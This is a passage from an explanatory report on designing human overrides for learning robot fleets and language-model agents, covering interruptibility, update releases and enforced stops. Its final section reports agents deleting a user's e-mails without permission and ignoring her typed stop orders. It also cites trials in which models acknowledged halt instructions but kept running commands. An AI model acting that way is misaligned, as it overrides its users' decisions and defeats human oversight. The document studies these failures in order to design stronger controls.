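| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa (which works like Safe Sarsa) | They have no effect |
| Empirical Sarsa, the ordinary kind | It allows for overrides at later steps but not at the current one |
| Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those that earn most | They allow for all overrides |

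Ignoring every override is not always good. In one test, an agent on a small grid could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random, which made its goal harder to reach. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink because they ignored the random moves just as they ignored an operator's commands. The other two algorithms learned to avoid the whisky. A warehouse robot that learned like the first two might keep using a rough floor that damages its steering.

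Developers can get both cases right by choosing what to record. Q-learning ignores the override if the log contains the action the robot carried out, but takes it into account if the log contains the action the policy proposed, because the override then becomes part of how the world responds to that action. In the shortcut example, driving on has a value of 10 because the log contains the actions carried out. If the log had shown "drive on" for the trips on which the operator turned the robot back, the value of driving on would have averaged 7, and Q-learning would have chosen the detour too.

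Later work gives different advice for different algorithms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training value estimates on the action carried out, since otherwise the learner credits results to actions that never happened. But on-policy algorithms learn only from actions the current policy chose. For these, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) stores the action the policy proposed when it has been changed by a safety filter (a program that replaces unsafe actions). *FAITH* (2026) uses PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, to train a policy whose actions pass through a filter, and the policy adapts to the filter's interventions.

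Adapting to a permanent filter is desirable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained with a safety filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy, provided the filter prevents every failure, intervenes only when necessary, never changes, and stays in place after training. An automatic obstacle check might come close to meeting these conditions, but seven operators with different habits would not, and a fleet that had learned to rely on them could do badly when they were busy.

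### Giving each intervention a reason

The previous section treated interventions as valuable training data, but how useful they are depends on their cause. An operator provides information about the task when she steers a robot away from a shelf, but not when she stops it to replace its battery. Even with a correction, the fleet should learn from the damage to the shelf and the way she steered, and ignore the fact that she stepped in. The learner should therefore lower the value of scraping shelves without lowering the value of places where people intervene.

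*RLIF* (2023) uses the decision to intervene as the reward signal, so it needs no other measure of success. This can work if people step in only when the robot is doing badly, and the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study mostly did so when progress had stalled. In a working warehouse, though, people also interrupt robots for unrelated reasons, such as changing a battery, and the robot would learn from the interruption that it had just made a mistake.

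A reason code, a short label saved with each intervention, lets the learner separate these cases. Suppose that out of 100 trips down the shortcut, 50 are uninterrupted and earn 10 each. On the other 50, an operator turns the robot back, either because of the cleaners, in which case the trip earns 4, or because the robot has scraped a shelf, in which case the company scores the trip at −20.

| Reasons for turning back | Average of all 100 trips | Average without any of the 50 | Average without the cleaning trips |
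|---|---|---|---|
| 48 for cleaning, 2 for scrapes | 6.5 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 40 for cleaning, 10 for scrapes | 4.6 | 10 | 5.0 |

The detour is worth 8, so the shortcut is better in the first case, once the cleaners have gone, and the detour is better in the second. A learner that counts every trip chooses the detour both times, and one that discards every interrupted trip chooses the shortcut both times. A learner has to use the reasons for the interruptions to choose correctly in both cases. It can safely leave out the trips interrupted by cleaners because the robot's driving doesn't affect whether the cleaners turn up.

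*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, already has a simple reason code. It distinguishes termination, when the task itself has ended, from truncation, when something outside the task has cut it short. Suppose robot 57 is carrying a bin, with an estimated 8 in reward still to come, when somebody stops it to change its battery. The learner records a future value of zero if the log marks this as termination, but keeps the estimate of 8 if the log marks it as truncation. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also recommends keeping the estimate when a time limit that is not part of the task cuts it short.

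A fleet needs a few more codes than that:

| Reason | What the learner should do |
|---|---|
| The robot was making a mistake | Keep the outcome, and use the operator's actions as examples or hints |
| Battery, maintenance, cleaning or operator practice | End the recording at the takeover, estimate the remaining value, and do not imitate the operator |
| An operator stopped another robot nearby | Leave out the time spent waiting |
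| A permanent automatic limit | Learn to work within it |
| Unclear | Keep the outcome, but do not imitate the operator until somebody has reviewed the case |

Stops that the company announces in advance, such as the update every Monday at noon, don't fit any of these rows. The robot should put down its bin before they happen, so it has to take them into account. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

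### Where this fails

Operators don't always know why they stepped in. If a robot looked too fast near the cleaners, the reason is partly that the cleaners were there and partly how the robot was driving. Choosing a reason code also takes time. Five extra seconds on each call would raise the mean wait in the warehouse from 29 seconds to about 36, and a busy operator may pick the first code on the list. The company should fill in codes automatically where it can, for example from the cleaning and maintenance schedules, and ask the operator only about the rest.

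Some mislabelling does no harm. In the case with ten scrapes, the learner still chooses the detour if operators label at least four correctly and the rest as cleaning. Labelling a scrape as cleaning is more serious than labelling a cleaning stop as a mistake, because the first hides damage and the second usually only makes the route longer. Unclear cases should therefore keep their outcomes, although too many of them would again lead robots to avoid places where people stop them.

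The mathematical guarantees are also weaker for a modern fleet, because the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa concern agents that store a separate value for each state and action. In a neural network, training on one situation changes the estimates for others, and El Mhamdi and colleagues leave that case open. They warn that a network might fit too closely to the states that interruptions push agents into, and suggest training more often on experience from agents that have gone a long time without interruption. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible.

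A general-purpose model adds another difficulty because it learned much of what it knows from text and video that the fleet did not collect. Some of that material probably describes interruptions and how people respond to them. Codes in the warehouse log cannot change what the model learned from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers place shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. A stop command should then work regardless of what the model has learned about being stopped.

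An agent may behave badly just after an interruption, even if training ignores interruptions perfectly. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone whose policy had a memory and used limited sensor data to avoid other aircraft. During an override, the memory kept updating from manoeuvres that the policy had not chosen, and the risk of collision rose after the policy regained control.

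The researchers tried three designs that give the policy's memory information about the interruption. The best reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with an ordinary policy with memory, and it performed no worse on flights without interruptions. The simulated drone flew at constant speed in two dimensions, so the figure may not carry over to a warehouse. Still, the result suggests that a robot's policy should have a record of each interruption while the robot is driving, even when the learner excludes that interruption from its estimate of the aisle's value.

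## Releasing updates while humans can still override

When version 13 is ready at noon on Monday, operators are typically helping or driving about five of the 200 robots. At least one operator is nearly always doing this, so the company has to install the update while people control some of the robots. It needs rules for what happens when an update conflicts with a human command.

### Which instruction wins

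| Situation | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An update is ready while a human command is active | The command stands, and the robot does not load the update | The operator is responding to what is in front of the robot, while the update follows a calendar |
| An operator has control of the robot | The robot keeps its version until she hands back control | She should return it to the policy she took it from |
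| An expert has restricted what robots may do in one place | The restriction survives every update until someone lifts it | The engineers who trained the new version may not know why she set it |
| Someone has the authority to stop the fleet | The same person can freeze releases | An update could otherwise change the robots while people are still looking for the fault |

A software update can accidentally break the rule about active commands. Suppose an operator has paused robot 57 beside a colleague. Installing version 13 restarts the robot's software, which starts up in autonomous mode, and the robot drives off. The pause has to be stored where a restart will not erase it. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the 96-robot study described earlier, gives each robot a permanent record, called a station, and a replaceable software process, called a worker. The station holds anything that must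 survive a crash. A warehouse should keep pauses, held versions and restrictions there too.

Keeping a robot on one version takes more work when the policy does not run on the robot. In the 96-robot system, cloud servers compute the actions for whichever robots are waiting. To keep robot 57 on version 12 after the hand-back, the servers would have to keep a copy of that version running and send the robot's requests to it. The robot could not stay on version 12 by refusing a download.

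After the robot gets control back, it should also finish its current fetch before loading version 13. The operator has just checked the path that version 12 plans to take, and version 13 might take a different one. At 6,000 fetches an hour, each of the 200 robots completes one every two minutes, so the delay is short.

A local restriction might ban robots from aisle 9 because a shelf is leaning. The restriction belongs in the routing software rather than the model, where retraining could weaken it. Restrictions accumulate, and after a year nobody may remember why robots avoid aisle 9. The software can record who set each restriction and why, and remind that person every week until somebody lifts it. This is safer than an expiry date, which could end the ban while the shelf is still leaning.

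More people can be allowed to freeze releases than to stop the fleet, because a mistaken freeze only delays an improvement, while a mistaken stop loses 100 fetches a minute. Whoever set a freeze should have to agree before it is lifted, or a manager if that person has gone home.

### Loading between episodes or in the middle of one

Fleets that learn while they work can release updates far more often than once a week. Wang and colleagues send out a new policy every 50 training steps, and each robot loads it between attempts at a task. In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, the median time from publication to loading was 38 seconds, and 99% of deliveries finished within 55 seconds. Most of that time went to transferring files over the network. *SOP* also applies updates at safe boundaries, such as between episodes, because changing the policy mid-episode can corrupt the recording.

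In the 96-robot system, the cloud servers receive new weights every 500 training steps while the robots continue working. A robot halfway through packing a phone could therefore receive actions from two versions of the model. Each reply includes its version number, so the records at least show when this happens.

Loading an update in the middle of a task brings an improvement into use sooner, but it can cause several problems. If version 12 has begun to pass a pallet on the left and version 13 would pass it on the right, the robot may change direction when it is too close to do either. If the fetch then fails, the engineers cannot easily tell which version caused the failure. An operator who approved the path will also see the robot abandon it. In a warehouse, waiting for the end of a fetch delays an update by at most about two minutes, so ordinary updates should wait. A truck on a ten-hour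 journey may need to update before the journey ends, such as at its next fuel stop.

The interval between updates also affects how well the fleet learns. With 16 robots learning to pack phones, the researchers behind *Learning from Fleet Experience* tried three:

| Training steps between updates | Success at phone packaging |
|---|---|
| 100 | 75.0% |
| 500 | 86.7% |
| 1,500 | 80.0% |

Long intervals may delay the use of better policies, while very short ones may let the robots collect too little experience under each version. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the gap between 500 and 1,500 steps is only eight successes and could be due to chance. The result also doesn't show that Wang and colleagues' 50-step interval is too short, because the two systems use different learning methods and a step may not represent the same amount of training in both.

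Neither study measured how frequent updates affect the operators who step in. An operator cannot learn the weak points of a version that lasts ten minutes. Engineers cannot test it properly either, since ten robots would produce less than two robot-hours of evidence in that time. A company that wants continuous learning could confine it to a small group of closely watched robots and release a weekly snapshot of their policy to the rest.

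### Fixed tests and compatibility

Each release should begin by testing the new version on the same set of situations. Suppose there are 1,000 situations. Version 12 handles 900 and version 13 handles 930, but version 13 fails in 60 of the 900 that version 12 handled. The compatibility score introduced in the first section is then 840/900, or 93%. Version 13 has fixed 90 failures and added 60. These new failures make up most of its remaining 70, and they occur in situations where operators no longer expect trouble.

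The web game that Bansal and colleagues used to study this effect shows why it matters which objects the program gets wrong. Suppose that before the update, the program gave wrong advice about blue squares. After a compatible update, it might be wrong only about small blue squares. Players who still distrusted its advice on every blue square would miss some good advice but have no new errors to learn. An incompatible update introduced errors on objects for which players had learned to trust the program's advice.

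The researchers distinguish two standards of compatibility. An update is locally compatible with a user if it is still right wherever the old version was right and she trusted it. It is globally compatible if it is still right wherever the old version was right, regardless of who was using it. A warehouse with seven operators, each with her own idea of what robots do well, should aim for the global standard, though few updates will meet it completely.

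Engineers can train for compatibility. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss L, which measures how wrong the new model is:

L_c = L + λ × D.

D is the new model's loss on the cases the old model got right, and zero on all others. With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice. The researchers also tried penalising any departure from the old model's predictions, but this pushes the new model to copy the old one's mistakes too.

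They tested the penalty on classifiers that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. At first, raising λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more. Without the penalty, compatibility scores were hard to predict. On hospital deaths, a small neural network scored 0.76 and a simpler model 0.40, while on reoffending the simpler model scored higher, at 0.72 against 0.53. A company therefore has to measure compatibility for each update, because it cannot infer it from the type of model. Researchers working on image classifiers have since studied the same problem under the name "negative flips".

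The compatibility score is harder to interpret for robots because the same version can succeed in a situation once and fail the next time. Suppose version 12 has a 90% chance of success in each of the 1,000 situations. It passes about 900 on one run and about 810 of those again on a second run, so its compatibility with itself is only 90%. Version 13's score of 93% would then be no cause for concern. The engineers should first measure version 12's compatibility with itself, and repeat each situation several times.

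### Replaying interventions and testing the override channel

The fixed tests contain only situations somebody thought to include, and the intervention records add ones that caused trouble in practice. For each intervention, the engineers can give version 13 the camera images from the seconds before the takeover and compare its proposed action with version 12's and the operator's. If version 12 stopped at the hanging film and version 13 would push through it, someone should look at that case before Monday.

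Replay is limited because the recorded images show only what happened after version 12's actions. If version 13 turns left where version 12 turned right, the engineers need a simulator or a real robot to see what happens next. They should also keep some recent interventions out of the training data, because a policy trained on a recording may do well on it without being ready for the next similar case.

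The engineers should next test the override channel, because an update to the model can impair it even if the stop button is unchanged. For example, a larger model might occupy the robot's processor for longer and delay a stop command, or it might queue two seconds of movement instead of one. The engineers should check on a few test robots that a stop works while the policy is computing, that a takeover deletes the longer queue, and that the robot brakes when the connection drops. If 300 stops in a row succeed, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At 20 seconds per stop, five robots can finish the 300 stops in 20 minutes. The company should not release any version that fails this test, however well it fetches bins.

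### What ten robots can show

Version 13 then goes to ten robots while the other 190 keep version 12, which is called a staged release. Under version 12, each robot calls for help 0.5 times an hour on average. In two and a half hours, the ten robots work for 25 robot-hours, so they should make about 12.5 calls if the rate is unchanged and 25 if it has doubled.

If calls arrive independently, the chance of exactly k calls when the mean is m follows the Poisson distribution:

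P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

The engineers decide beforehand to roll back at 19 or more calls. If the mean is still 12.5, they will roll back by chance about 5% of the time. If the mean has doubled to 25, they will roll back about 91% of the time. An afternoon is therefore enough to catch a doubling, but they would miss a 50% increase about half the time. Catching that increase with 90% probability would take roughly 85 robot-hours, or eight and a half hours with ten robots.

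Serious events, such as hitting a person, are much harder to rule out. If they occur at a rate of r per robot-hour, the chance of seeing none in 25 robot-hours is e⁻²⁵ʳ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/25, or 0.12. Seeing none in that time therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.12 per robot-hour, which across 200 robots would mean 24 serious events an hour. To rule out rates above one per 10,000 robot-hours, the company would need 30,000 robot-hours without a serious event, or 150 hours with the whole fleet running. Protection against rare accidents has to come from speed limits, obstacle checks and other rules outside the model.

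Version 13 could be making fewer calls because it fails without calling, so the engineers should also count bins that never arrive. If 1% of fetches normally fail, the ten robots should have about 7.5 failures in 750 fetches. Rolling back at 13 or more failures would catch a doubled failure rate only 73% of the time, so the engineers need a longer stage to judge failures than to judge calls.

The company should also pick some robots with each kind of gripper. In the earlier example, 30 of the 200 robots had a different gripper, and ten robots picked at random would include none of those 30 about 19% of the time. The company should compare the ten with robots on version 12 working in the same aisles at the same hours, because a busy afternoon raises the number of calls under any version. Calls also come in clusters. If eight of 19 calls come from one strip of reflective tape, the company has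 found one fault, and the Poisson calculation no longer applies.

The ten robots make about five calls an hour, few enough for one operator to answer most of them. She would get to know version 13 before the full release and could tell her colleagues what to expect. If the counts stay normal, the company can widen the release to 50 robots and then to all 200. Fifty robots accumulate another 25 robot-hours every half hour, but the company should still wait at least a full day before expanding further, because some faults may appear only in the evening light or during the night shift.

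The engineers should not check the count every few minutes and react to the first high figure, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm well above 5%. However, a single serious event should be enough to stop the release.

### Knight Capital's release

A staged release also has to reach every machine it is meant for. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million because a staged release was incomplete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

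Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. From 27 July, it copied new software to its order router a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when they were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

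The days of staging probably gave Knight false reassurance, because the programme had not opened and the servers were not yet receiving the orders that would reveal the fault. Similarly, ten warehouse robots could run version 13 all afternoon without meeting any hanging film, and their results would not show how the new version handles it. The company should list the situations the update is meant to handle differently and check that the robots have met them, or create them on purpose.

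From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg and the router. These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with those going in. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

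While the router was still trading, staff tried a rollback by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight's software contained no learned model, but the same mistakes could happen with any update to many machines. A warehouse should check the version running on each robot rather than rely on the installer's list. When a release goes wrong, staff should park the robots before looking for the cause, because stopping a warehouse for half an hour does much less harm than letting 200 robots act on a fault while staff diagnose it.

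### Rolling back

Knight's rollback failed because the flag's meaning had changed and orders still carried the flag. The same could happen in the warehouse. Suppose the release of version 13 also changes the operators' desks, so that "continue" sends code 4, which the robot software released with version 12 treats as "reverse". If the engineers restore the old robot software but leave the new desk software in place, every operator who presses "continue" will send a robot backwards. The company has to restore the model, the robot software, the desk software and the thresholds for calling help together, and rehearse this on test robots before the release.

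For operators, a rollback is also an update. In the fixed tests, version 13 handled 930 situations, and version 12 handled 840 of those. Rolling back therefore has a compatibility score of 840/930, or 90%, compared with 93% for updating from version 12 to version 13. The lower score hardly matters two hours after the update, because operators still remember version 12. But after two months they may have learned to trust version 13 in the 90 situations it fixed, so before rolling back, the company should warn them that version 12 fails in those situations.

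The order of precedence applies to rollbacks too. A robot under human control keeps its version until the human hands back control, and the ban on aisle 9 stays in force. If someone has frozen releases, no rollback should start automatically, but the people in charge should still be able to order one.

### The cost of restarting everyone

The simplest way to make sure every robot has the right version is to stop the whole fleet and restart it. For a weekly update this takes little time, since a five-minute stop is about 0.05% of the week. The downtime becomes substantial if the system restarts every robot whenever one has a fault.

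*Learning from Fleet Experience* gives a formula for the share of time that remains for work:

A = 1 / (1 + N × λ × t).

N is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot-hour and t is the time a restart takes. A run with 96 robots lasting almost seven working hours had 19 fault events, such as a network failure or a flat battery. That gives a λ of 0.0288, or one event in the fleet every 22 minutes. The researchers did not measure full restarts, so they calculated the result for three assumed durations. The 200-robot figures below apply the same fault rate to the warehouse.

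| Restart time | 96 robots | 200 robots | 1,024 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 91.6% | 83.9% | 50.4% |
| 5 minutes | 81.3% | 67.6% | 28.9% |
| 10 minutes | 68.5% | 51.0% | 16.9% |

A bigger fleet loses a larger share of robot time because it has more faults and each fault stops more robots. When the researchers restarted only the affected robot, faults cost 1.3% of robot time, and the formula predicts the same share for any fleet size. The formula assumes that the fault rate per robot stays constant as the fleet grows, and it leaves out failures of shared servers or the shared network.

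Making robots wait for one another also slows the fleet. The researchers replayed the run with each update delayed until every robot had finished its current attempt. The fleet would have completed only 33% as many attempts, because each round would have lasted as long as its slowest robot or longest pause. This is another reason to let 195 robots update while five stay on version 12.

Restarting robots one at a time risks bringing a robot back on a different version. In the 96-robot system, a restarted inference server loads the current policy. If an operator were holding robot 57 on version 12 when its server failed, the robot might get version 13 without anyone deciding to change it. The server should therefore check the robot's permanent record before it sends any actions.

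### When waiting is dangerous

These rules all delay updates, which is a problem if the current version is dangerous. Before the Nagoya crash, for example, the airline had put off the autopilot modification because it didn't consider the work urgent.

Suppose the company discovers that version 12 often fails to notice people in yellow rain jackets, which causes a near miss once in every 1,000 robot-hours. The company has a fix and tests it on ten robots for two and a half hours. During the test, the other 190 robots work for 475 robot-hours on version 12, with an expected 0.475 near misses. The test would also probably miss a rare new fault. Even if the fix caused a near miss every 100 robot-hours, ten times as often as the original fault, the ten robots would have a 78% chance of finishing the test without one.

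A short test is much more worthwhile. A 15-minute delay would lead to about 0.05 near misses. The ten robots should make one or two calls in that time, and five or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The test can therefore catch a fix that makes robots stop in every aisle, the kind of gross failure a rushed change is likely to cause. The test of the override channel should stay, because it takes only 20 minutes and can run while engineers prepare the release.

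Before releasing any fix, though, the company should reduce the danger by restricting the robots. A supervisor can limit all 200 to walking pace, or ban them from the loading bay where people wear the jackets. Such a restriction takes effect in seconds and does not depend on a model trained in a hurry. It slows work somewhat but keeps people safe while the fix goes through the normal stages. The restriction stays until somebody has checked that the fix works, even after all the robots have it.

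Robots under human control can receive an urgent fix without breaking the order of precedence. While an operator drives robot 57, version 12 is not choosing the robot's movements, so its failure to detect yellow jackets matters less. The robot can download the fix in the background and load it at hand-back, when it is standing still, instead of finishing its fetch on version 12. The operator's screen should show that the version is changing and display the new version's planned path, so that she checks the version that will drive.

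A warehouse robot in the middle of a fetch can nearly always stop safely, delete its queued movements, load the fix and plan again. A driverless car on a motorway must first reach a place where it can stop, so its company may have to accept some minutes of driving on the faulty version.

An urgent fix should not automatically override a freeze. The person who froze releases may have done so because of the fault that the fix repairs, in which case she will lift the freeze. But she may have seen a problem that the engineers have not, such as robots losing their stop command after an update. Calling her to ask takes a minute, and the speed limit can protect people in the meantime.

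## Overriding software agents that run on one language model

A warehouse robot can nearly always stop and wait without doing harm, but stopping a software agent halfway through a task can cause harm. Suppose the warehouse company has an office agent that moves next week's 100 deliveries from one courier to another by cancelling all the old bookings before making new ones. If somebody stops it after 60 cancellations, 60 deliveries have no courier. If it made the new bookings first, stopping it after 60 of them would leave 60 deliveries with two couriers, which wastes money but still gets the parcels to the customers. A software agent has a safe fallback state only if somebody has arranged its steps so that it can stop safely between any two of them.

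A software agent of this kind runs on a large language model, which by itself only produces text. A program around the model, called a harness, sends it the conversation so far, carries out any actions requested in its reply (tool calls), and repeats this until the work is done. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out the decisions that harness builders face, including what should happen when the agent is stopped.

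The agent may also start helper agents that each work on part of the task, so a stop command has to reach all of them. Some of its actions, such as certain payments and deletions, are irreversible. The company pays a supplier for access to the model rather than training it. Many other organisations' agents run on the same model, and the supplier decides when to update it.

### Approval, interruption and takeover

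OpenAI's ChatGPT agent launched in 2025 with several of the forms of override found in robot fleets. The agent requests permission before consequential actions, and the user can interrupt it, take over its browser or stop the task at any point.

Requiring approval lets the user veto an agent's action. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks for confirmation before an action that could be hard to reverse or that commits the user to something, such as a booking or a payment, even on websites the user has already allowed it to visit. Separating permission to visit a website from approval of an action makes sense, because someone who lets an agent compare prices in a shop has not agreed to buy anything.

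An interruption changes the task without ending it. For example, the user might tell the courier agent to leave fragile parcels with the old firm, and the agent would continue with the rest.

In a takeover, the user operates the browser herself, typically to log in or to get past a page where the agent is stuck. OpenAI says that ChatGPT agent captures no screenshots during this time, which helps to protect passwords. When the user hands back control, the agent tries to continue from where it was, but it may have to set up the run again or ask her for more help. Unlike a robot that keeps recording while a human drives, it has no pictures of what she did. If she also changed the delivery address while logged in, the agent may not find out unless she mentions it.

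### How people use approval and interruption

The best usage figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with the company's models. Many concern Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

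| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder reported the same figures under a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but these users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched.

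In 32% of interruptions users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Most interruptions were not emergency stops, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of whether a user would catch a harmful action in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than the half-hour attention span that Bainbridge described.

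Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a robot's escalation, asking for clarification fails as a safeguard when the agent is confidently wrong. Among other customers' agents, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps to check, so people supervise them less closely even though more can go wrong. Claude itself made these classifications and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

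Frequent requests for approval may also train people to click yes. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts the approval rate at 93%. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure carelessness, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approved.

Asking users for approval less often should help. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. A user would need 83 minutes to approve 1,000 actions at five seconds each. If the agent asked only about the eight irreversible ones, she could spend a minute on each and finish in eight minutes. However, the harness would have to recognise every irreversible action, because any it missed would run without her approval. For payments and deletions, it should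 use a fixed list of tools that always need approval instead of relying on the model's judgement.

Users of programming agents get more practice than operators of a reliable robot fleet. Anthropic reports in a later study that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This gives them practice at supervising, but their own programming skills may still decline.

### Changing the instructions halfway through

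*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can continue properly after an interruption. It used 165 tasks on websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A language model rewrote each task as an initial request and a later message that added, corrected or withdrew a detail. The agent began working on the initial request and received the later message about 60% of the way through.

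When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, met the final request within the next 30 actions in about 55% of tasks. Mistral Large 3 did so in about 23%. Most successes came within the first ten actions, so an agent that has not adapted by then probably won't.

Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request in 91 of the 165 tasks when it received the message, and in 22 in the comparison runs, where it did not. The message turned a success into a failure in only one task. The agent clearly used the new information, but the experiment does not show how much harm the interruption did, because the agent might have failed some of the tasks even with full instructions from the start. Newer models may do better.

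A company can treat an interruption like the hand-back of a robot. Before the agent continues, it should list what it has done and what it now plans to do, and the user should confirm. The courier agent might report that it has already moved 12 fragile parcels, which its user would otherwise discover only when they arrived broken.

### When typing "stop" fails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that ran on her own computer and took instructions through a messaging app. It began deleting e-mails without asking. A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then sending three more messages by 6:03 telling it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the computer.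 IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host".

Yue thought the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary so that the rest fits within the model's limit. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that she had tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox. That inbox was evidently too small to reveal the problem. It is unclear how much e-mail she lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete e-mails. Both reports rely on Yue's account.

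Compaction explains why the agent acted without permission, but not why it ignored Yue's messages. The messages may not have reached the model in time. Joshi points out that some harnesses hold any message that arrives during a turn until the turn ends. A "stop" would then reach the model only after the deletions had finished. Yue's posts don't show whether this happened.

Even when a typed order to stop reaches the model, it is only more text, and the model may give the unfinished task more weight. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a harmless server check and told them partway through to stop. In 20 trials with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the order arrived as a message in the conversation. The agents acknowledged it every time but never obeyed it, and ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job.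 In another 20 trials, the order appeared in the output of a command, and the agents neither acknowledged nor obeyed it.

A model has good reason to distrust orders in command output, because an attacker could have put them there, but that reason does not apply to a message in the conversation. Some models do better, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 trials when the order appeared in command output.

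Munirathinam then had the harness watch for the halt order and end the agent's loop. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials with six models. When the agents had to stop on their own, only 28 of 120 did, and the agents took 195 further actions in total. He acknowledges that the design guarantees the perfect score, since the model never gets another turn. The experiments are small, but they show why an enforced stop is stronger. It doesn't depend on the model receiving, remembering or obeying an instruction, and an update to the model cannot weaken it.

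The same applies to permission. Yue wanted only suggestions, so an agent whose login let it read e-mail but not delete it could have done the job. Her messages would then have been safe from deletion even if her instruction had been lost from the conversation.

### What has to be halted

Ending the agent's loop may leave some of its work running. Joshi pressed the interrupt key while his own harness was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and took effect. Willison describes a similar problem with scheduled tasks in Cowork, an agent from Anthropic. If the computer is asleep or the app is closed at the scheduled time, Cowork skips the task, then runs it automatically when the computer wakes or the app opens, so closing the app to stop a task only postpones it.

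| What may still be active | What to do outside the model |
|---|---|
| The agent | Block new requests to the model and new tool calls |
| Commands already running | End their processes, then check that they have ended |
| Helper agents | Stop them together with the agent that started them |
| Open requests for approval | Withdraw them, so that a late click on "allow" does nothing |
| Queued jobs and messages | Hold them until a person has reviewed them |
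| Scheduled tasks and automatic restarts | Switch them off, and record that the stop was deliberate |
| Access to other services | Revoke the agent's passwords and keys, and end its open logins |

The last row matters most when actions are irreversible. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 36 actions in three minutes, and an agent with nine helpers working at the same rate takes 360 in total. If the company revokes their shared credentials, outside services will refuse all ten, even if nobody knows how many helpers there are. Revoking access can also leave a job half finished, and it stops every other program that uses the same credentials, so each task should have its own credentials.

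Restarting an agent after a stop also needs care. If its process ended while it was paying an invoice and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the agent may pay twice when it resumes. Joshi recommends that the harness record each such action before it starts. If no result is recorded, the model should receive a note that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before repeating the action.

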